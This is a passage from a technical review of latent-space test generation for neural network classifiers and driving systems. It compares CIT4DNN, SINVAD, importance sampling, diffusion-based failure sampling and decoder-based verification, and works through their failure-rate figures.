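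For the central 99%, CIT4DNN achieved about five times SINVAD's coverage and found more failures on two of the three datasets. On the third, MNIST, SINVAD found 842 failures and CIT4DNN found 671. A second pass with shuffled columns raised CIT4DNN's total to 1,339. The two passes together took 50 seconds, 1/360 of SINVAD's time.

The second pass roughly doubled the failures because it doubled the tests. The failure count therefore depends largely on how many images a tool can generate, and does not measure how many separate weaknesses the network has. Thousands of easily generated tests are an advantage if a computer can judge them all, but less so if people have to check the failures. The differential oracle can also count a disagreement over a malformed image as a failure.

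On every dataset, CIT4DNN achieved more than 50 times SINVAD's coverage between densities of 0.99 and 0.9999 and found more than 50 times as many failures there. SINVAD cannot target a chosen density, so this mainly confirms that a tool built for the task does it better. Dola and colleagues also counted CIT4DNN's failures separately for each zone, which provides some evidence about whether rare inputs are harder for a network.

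### What full coverage guarantees

CIT4DNN reaches 100% coverage by construction, but only of three-way combinations in one VAE's latent space. Its 14,700 tests for MNIST occupy at most one in 35 million of the boxes formed by all nine dimensions. The tests could easily miss a failure that requires four particular values to occur together. Each three-way combination may also appear in only one test, with one arbitrary setting of the other six dimensions.

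The guarantee also gives every interval equal weight, whether or not real images fall into it. For a VAE like the team's earlier one for Fashion-MNIST, which had a gap of nine empty intervals out of 20 in one dimension, close to half of the tests in an array would come from that gap.

Tests can cover the latent dimensions without covering the features that people care about. Byun and Rayadurgam note that nobody controls which human-understandable feature a latent dimension learns. Dola and colleagues could recognise slant in their MNIST VAE by changing latent values and looking at the results. The dimensions of their Fashion-MNIST models did not match recognisable features, so for one experiment the researchers had to sort the images by type of clothing instead.

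Features chosen by people avoid some of these problems. A developer can more easily act on a report that the network fails on thin, broken digits than on one that it fails in interval 17 of dimension 4. But such features are hard to define for complicated images. *Automated Feature Extraction for Testing Deep Learning Systems through Illumination Search*, by Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella, presents a successor to DeepHyperion-CS and reports that nobody could define measurable features for ImageNet photographs. The new tool therefore extracts features automatically from the inner layers of a network. Independent assessors found its groups of failing images understandable in more than 78% of cases, even though the individual features may mean nothing to a person. A similar study of CIT4DNN's failures could show whether images that share latent intervals also look alike.

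Large generative models have latent spaces that are harder to cover. BigGAN, which generates ImageNet photographs, has 128 latent dimensions. Dividing each dimension into 20 intervals gives about 2.7 billion three-way combinations, compared with 32 million for the largest latent space in the experiments. Dola expects general-purpose tools for building covering arrays to need too much time and memory at this scale, and suggests using the symmetry of the latent space to reduce the work.

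## Do rare inputs expose more faults, and what does that say about reliability?

In the CIT4DNN experiments, rarer tests caused failures more often on four of the five datasets. Dola and colleagues generated tests for five ranges of cumulative probability and counted a failure whenever two networks trained for the same task disagreed. The table gives the average number of failures over ten runs, with the failure rate per test in brackets. The first range, the central 99%, includes the next two.

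| Dataset | 0 to 0.99 | 0.49 to 0.99 | 0.94 to 0.99 | 0.99 to 0.9999 | 0.9999 to 0.999999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 768 (5.2%) | 795 (5.4%) | 1,266 (8.2%) | 1,792 (11.3%) | 3,145 (19.6%) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4,341 (24.4%) | 4,324 (24.3%) | 4,575 (25.4%) | 4,659 (25.6%) | 4,953 (27.0%) |
| SVHN | 5,537 (18.6%) | 5,519 (18.6%) | 5,998 (20.2%) | 6,492 (21.9%) | 7,320 (24.6%) |
| TaxiNet | 1,739 (12.9%) | 1,720 (12.7%) | 2,254 (15.4%) | 2,480 (16.3%) | 2,626 (17.0%) |
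| Udacity | 1,567 (6.0%) | 1,565 (6.0%) | 1,560 (6.0%) | 1,503 (5.8%) | 1,559 (6.0%) |

From the most common range to the rarest, the rate almost quadrupled on MNIST, rose by about a third on SVHN and TaxiNet, and by a tenth on Fashion-MNIST. The counts varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of at most 45, so chance in sampling the tests does not explain the increases. But each row comes from one VAE and one pair of networks. Training several pairs on the same data would show whether rare digits are hard for MNIST networks in general or only for these two.

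Dola and colleagues suggest that failures did not increase on Udacity because the number of tests did not. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the number of SVHN tests also barely changed and SVHN failures rose by 32%. The Udacity VAE is a more likely cause, because it had the worst fit of the five and generated nothing close to most real images. If latent vectors far from the origin don't decode to unusual driving scenes, there is no reason to expect them to cause more failures. Fashion-MNIST fits this pattern, with the second-worst FID and the second-smallest increase in failures, although FID scores for different datasets are not strictly comparable.

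### How often can two networks disagree?

Since at least one network is wrong whenever two disagree about an image with one true class, their error rates set an upper limit on disagreement:

$$P(\text{A and B disagree}) \le P(\text{A is wrong}) + P(\text{B is wrong})$$

The two MNIST networks misclassify 0.95% and 1.47% of the real test images, so they can disagree on at most 2.42% of them. The true figure is probably lower, because the networks are likely to share some mistakes. The same calculation works for the other two classification datasets:

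| Dataset | Real test images (upper limit) | Generated images, central 99% | Generated images, rarest zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.4% | 5.2% | 19.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 14.2% | 24.4% | 27.0% |
| SVHN | 8.3% | 18.6% | 24.6% |

On MNIST and SVHN, even ordinary generated images caused more than twice as much disagreement as real ones could, so part of the failure rate must come from using generated images. The covering array might be choosing odd combinations of latent values, or the decoder's images might differ from real ones in ways that cause failures. The decoder is the more likely cause, because Dola and colleagues found that CIT4DNN's tests in this range were as realistic as random samples from the same VAE. Measuring disagreement on those random samples would be an easy way to determine which is responsible.

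For SVHN, replacing real images with ordinary generated ones adds at least 10.3 percentage points to the disagreement rate, while going from ordinary generated images to the rarest adds only 6.0. For Fashion-MNIST the figures are 10.3 and 2.5. Only on MNIST is the effect of rarity clearly larger, at 14.3 points compared with at most 5.2. (The TaxiNet and Udacity networks output angles, and their published mean squared errors do not limit how often two outputs have opposite signs.)

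### Why might the failure rate rise?

The networks may really be weaker on rare inputs, because their training included few similar examples. *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information* (2024) gives a simple theoretical argument that a classifier's learned boundary is least reliable where training data are sparse. It considers a classifier that estimates the probability of a class from the share of nearby training examples that belong to it. For an input exactly on the true boundary between two classes, the correct estimate is 50%. The classifier's estimate will typically be off by about 5 percentage points with 100 examples nearby, but by about 25 with only four.

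The decoder may also be at fault. It has few training examples far from the centre too, and *Verification of deep probabilistic models* (2018) warns that models with normally distributed latent variables can produce garbage when those variables take extreme values. Some decoder faults may be invisible to people. In *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (2024), most networks trained to tell real images from those of good diffusion models were right more than 98% of the time. A digit classifier isn't trained to detect these differences, so it may ignore them. But if it does react to them, it could fail on a generated image that looks normal, whether that image is rare or ordinary.

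A third possibility is that rare latent vectors more often decode to images that fall between two classes. A VAE trained on all ten digits turns some latent vectors into shapes that are partly a 4 and partly a 9. *Classification at the Accuracy Limit* (2022) explains that even an ideal classifier makes errors where classes overlap. If 60% of the people who write a certain shape mean a 4 and 40% mean a 9, the best possible classifier labels it a 4 and is wrong 40% of the time. Two good networks could easily label such a shape differently, and retraining them would not help.

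### How could testers separate these explanations?

People could label a random sample of the failures from each zone without knowing which zone each image came from. A clear 4 that a network classifies as a 9 is a real mistake, an unrecognisable shape is a decoder fault, and an image that splits the labellers between 4 and 9 is ambiguous. If rarity exposes real weaknesses, the rate of clear mistakes should rise towards the rarest zone. Dola and colleagues checked by eye that samples of images looked realistic, but they did not report how many failures in each zone fell into each category.

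A tester could avoid the decoder by encoding real labelled images, calculating the radius of each latent vector and comparing error rates at different radii. MNIST's 10,000 test images should include about 500 in the range from 0.94 to 0.99 and 99 from 0.99 to 0.9999, but only one in the rarest zone. The 280,000 EMNIST digits that Byun and Rayadurgam used should include about 2,800 from 0.99 to 0.9999 and 28 in the rarest zone. If errors on real digits roughly doubled between the central 99% and the 0.99 to 0.9999 range, as disagreements did on generated digits, the increase could be explained without decoder faults.

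Testers can also keep the generated images fixed and change the network's training data. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Fijalkow and Gupta, 2019) did this with GANs that each produced a single digit, so the intended label was known. One set of GANs learned from the standard MNIST images and another from images that the researchers had rotated, sheared and shifted. All the classifiers scored above 99% on the real test set. On images from the second set of GANs, the largest classifier trained on standard data was wrong 6.2% of the time, while a classifier of the same size trained on the altered images was wrong 2.3% of the time. Since both were tested on the same generated images, most of the first classifier's errors came from a gap in its training.

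The remaining errors may come from the generator. When Fijalkow and Gupta showed 100 generated digits to five people, 4 were either rubbish or not correctly identified, so even a classifier with no weaknesses would miss some intended labels. They also trained two GANs on separate halves of a larger dataset and got much the same results from both. The errors are therefore less likely to depend on chance in one training run, but two GANs of the same design could share flaws.

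It would also help to count failures separately in the inner and outer rare zones. Dola and colleagues conclude that failures become more frequent as input density decreases, but the inner zone has a higher density than ordinary samples. If most failures came from the inner zone, that conclusion would be wrong, and ambiguous images would be the more likely cause.

### Do networks fail more on unusual real images?

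Dola and colleagues cite a study of real faults in deep learning systems, which found that networks make wrong predictions on inputs that are underrepresented in their training data. This supports the idea that rare inputs expose real weaknesses, but it doesn't support the size of the increases in the table.

Many errors on real images have no visible connection with rarity. *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models* (2020) examined test images that a classifier got wrong in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The misclassified images looked much like the training images, and no obvious visual difference set them apart from images the classifier got right. The paper suggests fitting a generative model to the classifier's inner features, where the difference may be easier to detect. A tester who only looks for images that are unusual in a VAE's latent space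 could miss errors like these.

The tail of a real dataset also contains bad labels. *A Tale Of Two Long Tails* (2021) distinguishes atypical examples, which are unusual but correctly labelled, from noisy ones, whose labels are wrong. To study how networks learn each kind, the researchers built training sets in which they knew which examples were which, for instance by shuffling the labels of some images. Nobody has this information for an ordinary dataset, so a high error rate on the strangest images could partly reflect labelling mistakes. Anyone who compares error rates at different radii should first check the labels of the most distant images.

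### How often would the failures occur in use?

A high failure rate in a rare zone adds little to the overall failure rate, because few inputs fall there. Multiplying each MNIST rate by the probability of its zone gives these figures:

| Range | Probability under the prior | Failure rate per test | Failures per million inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.99 | 0.99 | 5.2% | 51,900 |
| 0.99 to 0.9999 | 0.0099 | 11.3% | 1,120 |
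| 0.9999 to 0.999999 | 0.000099 | 19.6% | 19 |

The rarest zone has nearly four times the failure rate of the central 99% but contributes only about 1/2,700 as many failures. These figures are rough, because real MNIST digits cannot cause more than 24,200 disagreements per million, and CIT4DNN's rare tests contain more images with a single extreme value than random samples from the same zone would. But even if every input in the rarest zone caused a failure, the zone would contribute only 99 failures per million inputs, so a developer who wants to raise average accuracy should work on ordinary inputs.

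Rare failures can still matter if they do much more harm than common ones. A failure that is 2,700 times less frequent causes the same expected harm if each occurrence is 2,700 times worse. A difference that large is hard to imagine for a digit reader but not for a car, since the same perception error might cause slightly late braking on an empty road and a death at a crossing.

Rare failures also add up when a system handles many inputs. A service that reads 100 million digits a day would encounter about 1,900 failures from the rarest zone. When each failure is serious, even a few can be too many. Dola and colleagues mention that GM's Cruise recalled 300 vehicles after one of its driverless cars crashed into a San Francisco bus.

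The prior may also poorly reflect the inputs the network receives in use, for example when a car company collects its data in a dry region and sells its cars in a wet one. If inputs from the rarest zone made up 1% of all inputs in use, they would cause about 2,000 failures per million inputs instead of 19. Testing rare zones shows a developer which changes in the environment would be dangerous, even when it adds little to an estimate of today's failure rate.

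### Importance sampling

To estimate a small failure probability, a tester needs to oversample the rare inputs and then correct for having done so. Importance sampling does this by drawing $M$ inputs from a distribution $q$, called the proposal, instead of the real distribution $p$. It gives each failure a weight:

$$\hat{P}_f = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[x_i \text{ fails}]\;\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

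The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) notes that ordinary random sampling gives very unstable estimates for rare events, and that a well-chosen $q$ needs far fewer samples.

Suppose that a rare zone has a probability of 0.0001 and that the network fails on 10% of the inputs there and on none elsewhere. The true failure probability is 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000. A tester who draws 10,000 inputs from $p$ will probably find no failures. With importance sampling, the tester could draw half of the 10,000 inputs from the rare zone and give each of those a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. About 500 of them will fail, so the estimate is 500 × 0.0002 / 10,000 = 0.00001, which matches the true value. The estimate's typical error is about 4%. Ordinary sampling would need more than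 50 million inputs to be as accurate.

The estimate can be badly wrong if $q$ rarely samples a region where failures occur. Suppose the network also fails throughout a second region with probability 0.001 under $p$ but only 0.00001 under $q$. The true failure probability is then 0.00101. About nine times in ten, none of the 10,000 tests will fall in the second region, and the estimate will stay at 0.00001, a hundred times too low. In most of the other cases, one test lands there, and its weight of 100 raises the estimate to about 0.01, ten times too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which estimates rare failures of language models, calls this problem under-coverage. It can make an estimate far too low even when the proposal produces many more failures than ordinary sampling.

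A tester could apply importance sampling in a VAE's latent space quite easily, because the prior gives the target density $p$ and the tester chooses the sampling density $q$. Drawing a random direction and then a length from the rare zones gives points with known weights. CIT4DNN's tests lack these weights because the tests are chosen by a covering array and a solver. Adding a few thousand random tests from each zone would make it possible to estimate a failure probability, but only for images the decoder produces, including any that are malformed.

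### Generative models that learn where failures lie

When nobody knows where the failures are, a generative model can learn a suitable proposal distribution. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) lists several recent methods that use normalizing flows to do this. A normalizing flow is a generative model with an exactly reversible decoder, such as Glow. It can calculate the density of every sample it produces, which importance sampling needs to compute the weights.

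*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) used flows to estimate failure probabilities in simulations. The method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, a probability of 1 in 100,000 is the product of five steps that each have a probability of 1 in 10. The algorithm starts with random samples from $p$ and scores the safety of each in the simulator. It then favours lower scores and uses the gradient of the safety score to move the samples towards failure. After each step, it trains a flow to reshape the samples into a standard normal distribution. This makes successive distributions overlap more, so the ratio between them is easier to estimate. Multiplying the ratios gives the failure probability.

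In one experiment, a rocket had to land on a pad in gusty wind and missed about 2.3 times in 100,000. With the same number of simulations, neural bridge sampling estimated this rate with a typical error of about 10%, compared with 105% for ordinary sampling. The advantage was smaller on a harder problem with an irregular failure region, where the errors were 31% and 49%, respectively. Without the flow, neural bridge sampling did worse than ordinary sampling on that problem.

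Sinha and colleagues also compared two neural networks that drive a simulated racing car from images. The networks' average scores were almost the same, at 903 and 899, but one scored catastrophically low about 25 times per million runs and the other fewer than 10 times. This is good evidence for estimating rare failures separately from average performance, although the rates apply only to randomly generated tracks in one simulator.

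In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model to generate disturbances, such as sensor noise over time, that cause failures. Their method, DiFS, first trains the model on ordinary disturbances. It then generates new ones, simulates their effects, keeps those that come closest to failure and retrains the model on them. Each round brings the samples closer to the failure region.

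DiFS was tested on a simulated lunar lander that missed its pad only 5.6 times in 10 million. Ordinary sampling took 2 billion simulations, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core, to collect about 1,000 failures. DiFS used 100,000 simulations for training, after which 67% of its samples were failures. Of the failures found by ordinary sampling, 88% had a DiFS sample close to them. Adaptive stress testing, which trains an agent by trial and error to cause likely failures, reached a failure rate of 91%, but its samples were close to only 3% of those failures. It had found one way to make the lander miss and kept repeating it. A tool's failure rate therefore does not show how many kinds of failure it can find or how often failures would happen in use. The figure of 5.6 in 10 million came from ordinary sampling, not from DiFS.

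*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to a road junction where the cars' starting positions vary. In the one of its four scenarios where collisions were rarest, ordinary sampling found 1,028 collisions in 707 million simulations, or 1.45 per million. About 21% of the diffusion model's samples led to collisions. In the other three scenarios, that rate was between 0.5% and 1.6%, and in one of these the samples came close to only 43% of the known collisions. Estimates of the failure probability could be far too low if they relied on a proposal distribution with gaps like that.

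These experiments used fairly simple driving software. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) applied the same two methods to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulation, another vehicle cut in front of the truck while noise distorted the truck's estimate of its position. Ordinary sampling found no collisions in 2,000 runs. DiFS found nine in 300, and adaptive stress testing caused collisions in about 95% of its 300 runs, though the noise it used was much less likely to occur. As the researchers had expected, severe collisions were rarer than minor ones.

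Warner and colleagues judged four of the nine DiFS collisions unavoidable because the truck could not physically have braked hard enough, and they attributed the other five to the planner. This check, like asking whether a generated digit is still a digit, identifies failures that reflect an impossible test. They also deliberately modeled more noise than a sensor meeting the safety requirement should produce, so the results show how well the planner handles that noise rather than how often it will crash on the road.

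Diffusion models do not automatically supply the weights that importance sampling needs. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) addresses this problem by proving that, under certain assumptions, steering a diffusion model with a safety score amounts to importance sampling.

### Checking every point in a latent space

Sampling cannot prove that failures are absent. Verification tools are designed to do so by calculating limits on a network's output for a whole region of inputs. They need a region that is easy to describe. Nobody can write down every combination of pixel values that looks like a runway, but a box in a latent space is much easier to specify.

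In *Generate and Verify*, Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020) joined a decoder to a network that estimates a quantity from an image, so that the combined network maps a latent vector to an estimate. A verification tool can then prove that the error stays within a limit for every image generated from an interval of the latent space, or return a counterexample. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (2020) does something similar for all the images generated along a line between two latent vectors, such as images of a head gradually turning, and can also give upper and lower bounds on the probability of an error.

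Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, applied the idea to a network that steers an aircraft along a runway. Their GAN produces an 8-by-16-pixel image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two latent values. They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells and calculated the range of steering angles the network could choose in each. They used these ranges to prove that the aircraft stays on the runway from a large set of starting points and approaches the centre within 16 seconds.

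The proof covers only the images that the GAN can produce from the latent values checked, and Katz and colleagues had to leave some values out. The GAN often produced artefacts at the edge of its latent space, so they cut the range of each latent value from between −1 and 1 to between −0.8 and 0.8. This removed 36% of the latent square, including all its most extreme points, and hardly affected how closely the generator could match the training images. The decision was sensible, but it shows that where the decoder becomes unreliable, a tester using rare latent vectors has to choose between false alarms and leaving unusual conditions unchecked.

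*Verification of deep probabilistic models* proposes requiring a property to hold with high probability over the latent values instead of for every one. Fijalkow and Gupta define robustness similarly. Such definitions tolerate a few real failures as well as a few garbage images.

Later researchers have tried to build better decoders for verification. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses a VAE whose prior combines several normal distributions, to represent data that fall into distinct groups. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) reports that a GAN's latent values add far more variation than the camera produces, some of it in parts of the background that do not matter for control. The extra variation made the calculated range of possible movements up to 637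 times as large as with a decoder that produces one fixed image per state. A fixed image is easier to check but leaves out the variation that makes real camera images difficult.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) instead gives each latent value a physical meaning, such as a lighting condition. A box in the latent space then describes a known range of conditions, unlike a radius in a VAE's latent space. The paper tests this approach on a car that must brake before an obstacle, using camera images of 32 by 32 pixels. On colour images, its decoder matched the structure of unseen frames much better than an earlier GAN with 130 times as many parameters.

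The team also improved the verification procedure. For a greyscale version of the problem with an existing GAN, an earlier method had left 38% of the 10,000 cells of starting distance and speed undecided. The new procedure decided all 10,000 in 1,043 hours of GPU time, proving 6,536 safe and finding a failure in each of the other 3,464. For colour images with the new decoder, it had decided more than 80% after 550 hours. A cell counts as unsafe if even one combination of starting point and latent values leads to a failure, so these results don't measure how often failures occur.

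Akinwande and colleagues stress that the guarantees apply to the car with the simulated camera, and that no proof connects the decoder to a real camera. Even a small difference from the verified conditions can cause failures. Sinha and colleagues tested a network that another team had formally verified for driving a simulated car up a hill from a standing start. When they gave the car a tiny random initial speed, it failed about 16 times per million runs. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a guarantee that adapts to the conditions the system meets at test time, and evaluates it on an artificial example and a similar hill-climbing task.

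## How does feedback from the network guide a search for failures?

A feedback-guided search, unlike CIT4DNN, runs the network under test on each candidate image and uses the output to decide where in the latent space to look next. DeepXplore uses feedback in a similar way but searches over pixels. In a latent-space search, the decoder keeps most candidates recognisable.

### The nearest change of prediction

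Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) introduced an early method of this kind in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*. They objected that ordinary adversarial examples contain noise a classifier is unlikely to meet in use. Their method starts from a seed image and searches a GAN's latent space for the closest point whose image the classifier puts in a different class.

A GAN has no encoder, so Zhao and colleagues trained an extra network, the inverter, to find a latent vector for a real image. For a generator $G$, an inverter $I$ and a classifier $f$, the search looks for

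$$z^* = \arg\min_{z} \|z - I(x)\| \quad \text{such that} \quad f(G(z)) \neq f(x)$$

The basic algorithm draws 5,000 random points from a thin shell around the seed's latent vector, decodes them and runs the classifier on each image. If no prediction changes, it tries the next shell, 0.01 farther out. Otherwise it returns the closest point that changed the prediction. A second version starts with a wide range, narrows it each time a prediction changes, and gets similar results about four times as fast. Both versions need only the predicted class, so they also work on classifiers without gradients.

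On handwritten digits, the average distance to a changed prediction was 1.24 for a random forest (a set of decision trees) and 1.61 for LeNet, a neural network. At those distances, the basic algorithm would have to run the classifier roughly 620,000 to 800,000 times per seed.

Zhao and colleagues use the distance to measure robustness. LeNet needed a larger change than the random forest for 78% of the digits, and its test accuracy was also higher, at 98.7% against 90.5%. Across 80 classifiers, the distance generally rose with accuracy. A developer could therefore compare classifiers without labelled data.

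An image found this way is not necessarily an error, since its true class may change along with the prediction. In an experiment with photographs of churches and towers, the search sometimes got a church classified as a tower by changing a tree into a tower, so the new label was reasonable. In a small pilot study, people thought that 88% of the digits that fooled the forest looked handwritten, but only 71% of those that fooled LeNet. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that large changes can alter the true class. A larger share of these apparent failures is therefore likely to be false alarms when the classifier is better.

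The same search can target other kinds of failure. Zhao and colleagues used a generative model of sentences to test Google Translate, looking for English sentences with two verbs whose German translation had only one. They found that the translation of "People sitting in a living room eating" left out "eating".

### How SINVAD searches

*SINVAD* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020) uses a VAE, whose encoder directly supplies a starting point for any real image. It searches mainly with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates and repeatedly combines and alters the best ones. The journal version, *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* (2024), describes the search in more detail.

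The algorithm encodes a seed image $x_0$ and makes the starting population by adding standard normal noise to its latent vector. It decodes each candidate, runs the network under test on the image $x$, and computes a fitness score, where lower is better:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \infty & \text{if the prediction is the same as for } x_0 \\ \|E(x) - E(x_0)\| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $E$ is the encoder. Candidates that leave the prediction unchanged are useless, and the search ranks the rest by closeness to the seed, closest first. The fittest candidates become parents. Crossover cuts two parents' latent vectors at the same position and joins the first part of one to the second part of the other. Mutation then adds a little noise to the result. The algorithm also resets randomly chosen coordinates to the seed's values and concentrates mutation on the coordinates that matter most,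 which made the search much faster.

The resetting probably helps because SINVAD's VAE for handwritten digits has 400 latent dimensions, while the one Dola and colleagues used had nine informative dimensions. If most of the 400 carry no information, the starting noise adds a lot of distance without changing the image.

Suppose instead that a latent space has two dimensions, which control the slant of a 7 and the length of its top bar. The seed is at (1.0, −0.5), and the network gives it a probability of 0.80 of being a 7. With invented probabilities, three candidates might look like this:

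| Candidate | Latent vector | Probability of 7 | Probability of 1 | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.6, −1.3) | 0.25 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| B | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.96 | 0.02 | infinite |
| C | (2.2, −0.9) | 0.20 | 0.70 | 1.26 |

The algorithm drops B. Crossing A with C can give (1.6, −0.9), which has A's slant and C's bar. If the network gives this image 0.39 for a 7 and 0.51 for a 1, the prediction is still wrong and the fitness improves to 0.72. Resetting the slant would give (1.0, −0.9), which is even closer, but if the network classifies that image as a 7, its fitness is infinite. The search therefore settles just beyond the point where the prediction changes.

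### Other goals for the search

A tester can change what SINVAD looks for by changing the fitness function. One version searches for inputs with a chosen surprise score, the quantity used to compute surprise coverage. Its fitness is $|s(x) - t|$, where $s(x)$ is the input's score and $t$ is the target, so lower is better. The search uses hill climbing, which adds noise to one latent coordinate at a time and keeps the change if the fitness improves. When Kang and colleagues ran the same search on raw pixels, it reached a similar fitness but produced images resembling static, while the latent search produced digits.

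Another version, which appears only in the 2020 paper, looks for disagreements between two networks. Let $c$ be the class that the second network gives to the seed. The fitness is infinite if the first network also gives class $c$ to the new image. Otherwise it is the latent distance multiplied by

$$m = 2 + P_1(c \mid x) - P_2(c \mid x)$$

where $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the two networks' probabilities for class $c$. If the first network gives 0.1 and the second 0.9, $m$ is 1.2. If they give 0.45 and 0.50, it is 1.95. The search therefore favours images on which the networks differ strongly. The formula does not require a disagreement, though, because both networks could switch to the same new class and the fitness would still be finite.

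Kang and colleagues tried this on images of house numbers, using a network with nine hidden layers and the larger VGG-19. They showed examples on which the networks disagreed and suggested that a tester might notice patterns, such as one network performing poorly on grey backgrounds. They did not report how many disagreements they found, and they called the results far from conclusive.

### What the SINVAD experiments found

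The journal version tests whether the genetic search reaches the boundary between classes. It measures the gap between the network's two highest probabilities, which is close to zero for an input at the boundary.

| Dataset | SINVAD images | Ordinary test images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.064 | 0.996 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.133 | 0.919 |
| ImageNet, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels | 0.042 | 0.195 |

The search clearly works, but its fitness function was designed to produce such images, and a small gap isn't a fault if the image is ambiguous. People seem to find these images ambiguous. For 55% of the seed digits, they rated SINVAD's version as more confusing than the original and two pixel-based alterations.

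A more useful experiment tests which classes a network is likely to confuse. Each search starts from an image of one class and has another class as its target. Searches often fail to reach the target. The share that succeed, called the escape rate, indicates how easily the network confuses the two classes.

To test this, the researchers mixed up some training labels between pairs such as 0 and 1 and trained a network at each level of mixing. With up to 10% of labels mixed, the increase in the escape rate correlated with the amount of mixing at 0.88, compared with 0.53 for the error rate on ordinary test images. On the small ImageNet pictures, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.45. Above 20%, the error rate on ordinary test images tracked the amount of mixing about as well as the escape rate did.

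This is the best evidence in the paper that the search finds real faults, because the researchers knew what was wrong with the training data. But they measured the increase compared with a network trained on clean labels, which a developer with a mislabelled dataset would not have. The developer could still compare pairs of classes and investigate any that the network confuses more easily than their shapes suggest.

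The VAE limits what any such search can find. A classifier for ten ImageNet classes had an accuracy of 67.4% on the original pictures. Its accuracy fell to 59.5% after an advanced VAE encoded and decoded them, and to 32.6% after a simple VAE did. On MNIST, simple VAEs reproduced typical digits well even with very small latent spaces, but some turned an unusual 7 into a 3, a 4 or a 9. A latent space that is too small is therefore especially harmful to a search for rare failures.

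### Following the gradient

A genetic algorithm finds helpful changes by trial and error. A tester with access to the network's weights can use the gradient to find them directly. *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search* (Speth, Jasper and colleagues, 2025) combines this use of the gradient with a conditional VAE, whose decoder receives a class label as well as a latent vector. The label determines which traffic sign the decoder draws, for example, while the latent vector mostly controls features such as brightness and size. The tester can then use the known-label oracle.

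The search increases the classifier's loss, a measure of how wrong its prediction is. With the usual cross-entropy loss, this is

$$L(z) = -\ln P(c \mid D(z,c))$$

where $D$ is the decoder and $c$ the requested class. The loss is zero when the network is certain of the right class and grows as that probability falls. The algorithm draws a random latent vector $z$ and repeats the following step 20 times:

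$$\delta \leftarrow \text{clip}\left(\delta + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_z L(z+\delta)),\ -\epsilon,\ \epsilon\right)$$

The displacement $\delta$ starts at zero. Each step moves every coordinate by $\alpha = 0.05$ in whichever direction raises the loss, and the clip function keeps the total movement in each coordinate within $\epsilon = 0.5$.

Suppose a conditional decoder draws the earlier 7 at (1.0, −0.5). The network gives the right class a probability of 0.80, so the loss is 0.22. If the gradient of the loss is (0.5, −1.0), more slant and a shorter bar both raise the loss. The first step moves the point to (1.05, −0.55), where the probability should be about 0.74. After ten such steps, the point reaches its limit at (1.5, −1.0). If the network now gives 0.35 for a 7 and 0.55 for a 1, the search has found a failure. This image isn't rare, because one in five draws from a two-dimensional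 prior lies farther from the origin.

Calculating the gradient requires access to the inner workings of both the decoder and the network under test. When only the output is available, the tester can change one latent value at a time slightly and observe how the output changes, but this is slow. In *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026) compared the two approaches on a StyleGAN with 9,088 adjustable values. Finding the most influential values took 5.5 seconds with the gradient and 139.5 seconds without it. Changing the values found without the gradient also lowered the network's confidence much less than changing those found with it.

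### How much does the gradient help?

Speth and colleagues tested four networks, two on handwritten digits and two on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. They compared the search with random sampling from the same latent space. The first two numeric columns show the share of generated images that the network misclassified.

| Network | Random sampling | Gradient search | Expected failures from 21 random images |
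|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, simple network | 0.2% | 14.7% | 0.04 |
| Digits, SpinalNet | 0.3% | 23.9% | 0.07 |
| Signs, simple network | 7.8% | 75.9% | 1.6 |
| Signs, spatial transformer | 1.7% | 44.2% | 0.37 |

Per image, the search was 10 to 75 times as likely as random sampling to produce a failure. But each search runs the network 21 times, counting the final check, and a tester could use those runs on 21 random images instead. The last column shows how many failures to expect from those 21 images. For the simple traffic-sign network, random sampling would find about twice as many failures as the search (1.6 against 0.76). For both digit networks, the search would find three to four times as many as random sampling, though its steps also take more computation because of the gradient. The search is therefore most useful for networks that seldom fail.

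The failure rate ranged from 2.6% for "no entry" signs to 99.9% for "bicycles crossing" signs. Signs with few training images tended to have higher failure rates, though this may be partly due to the decoder, which learned from the same few images.

### Recovering a planted fault

Speth and colleagues also planted a fault by mislabeling training images with bright borders before training new versions of the traffic-sign network. The brighter the border, the more likely they were to mislabel the image. They then generated failing images and grouped them by latent vector, so that images in a group should share some feature.

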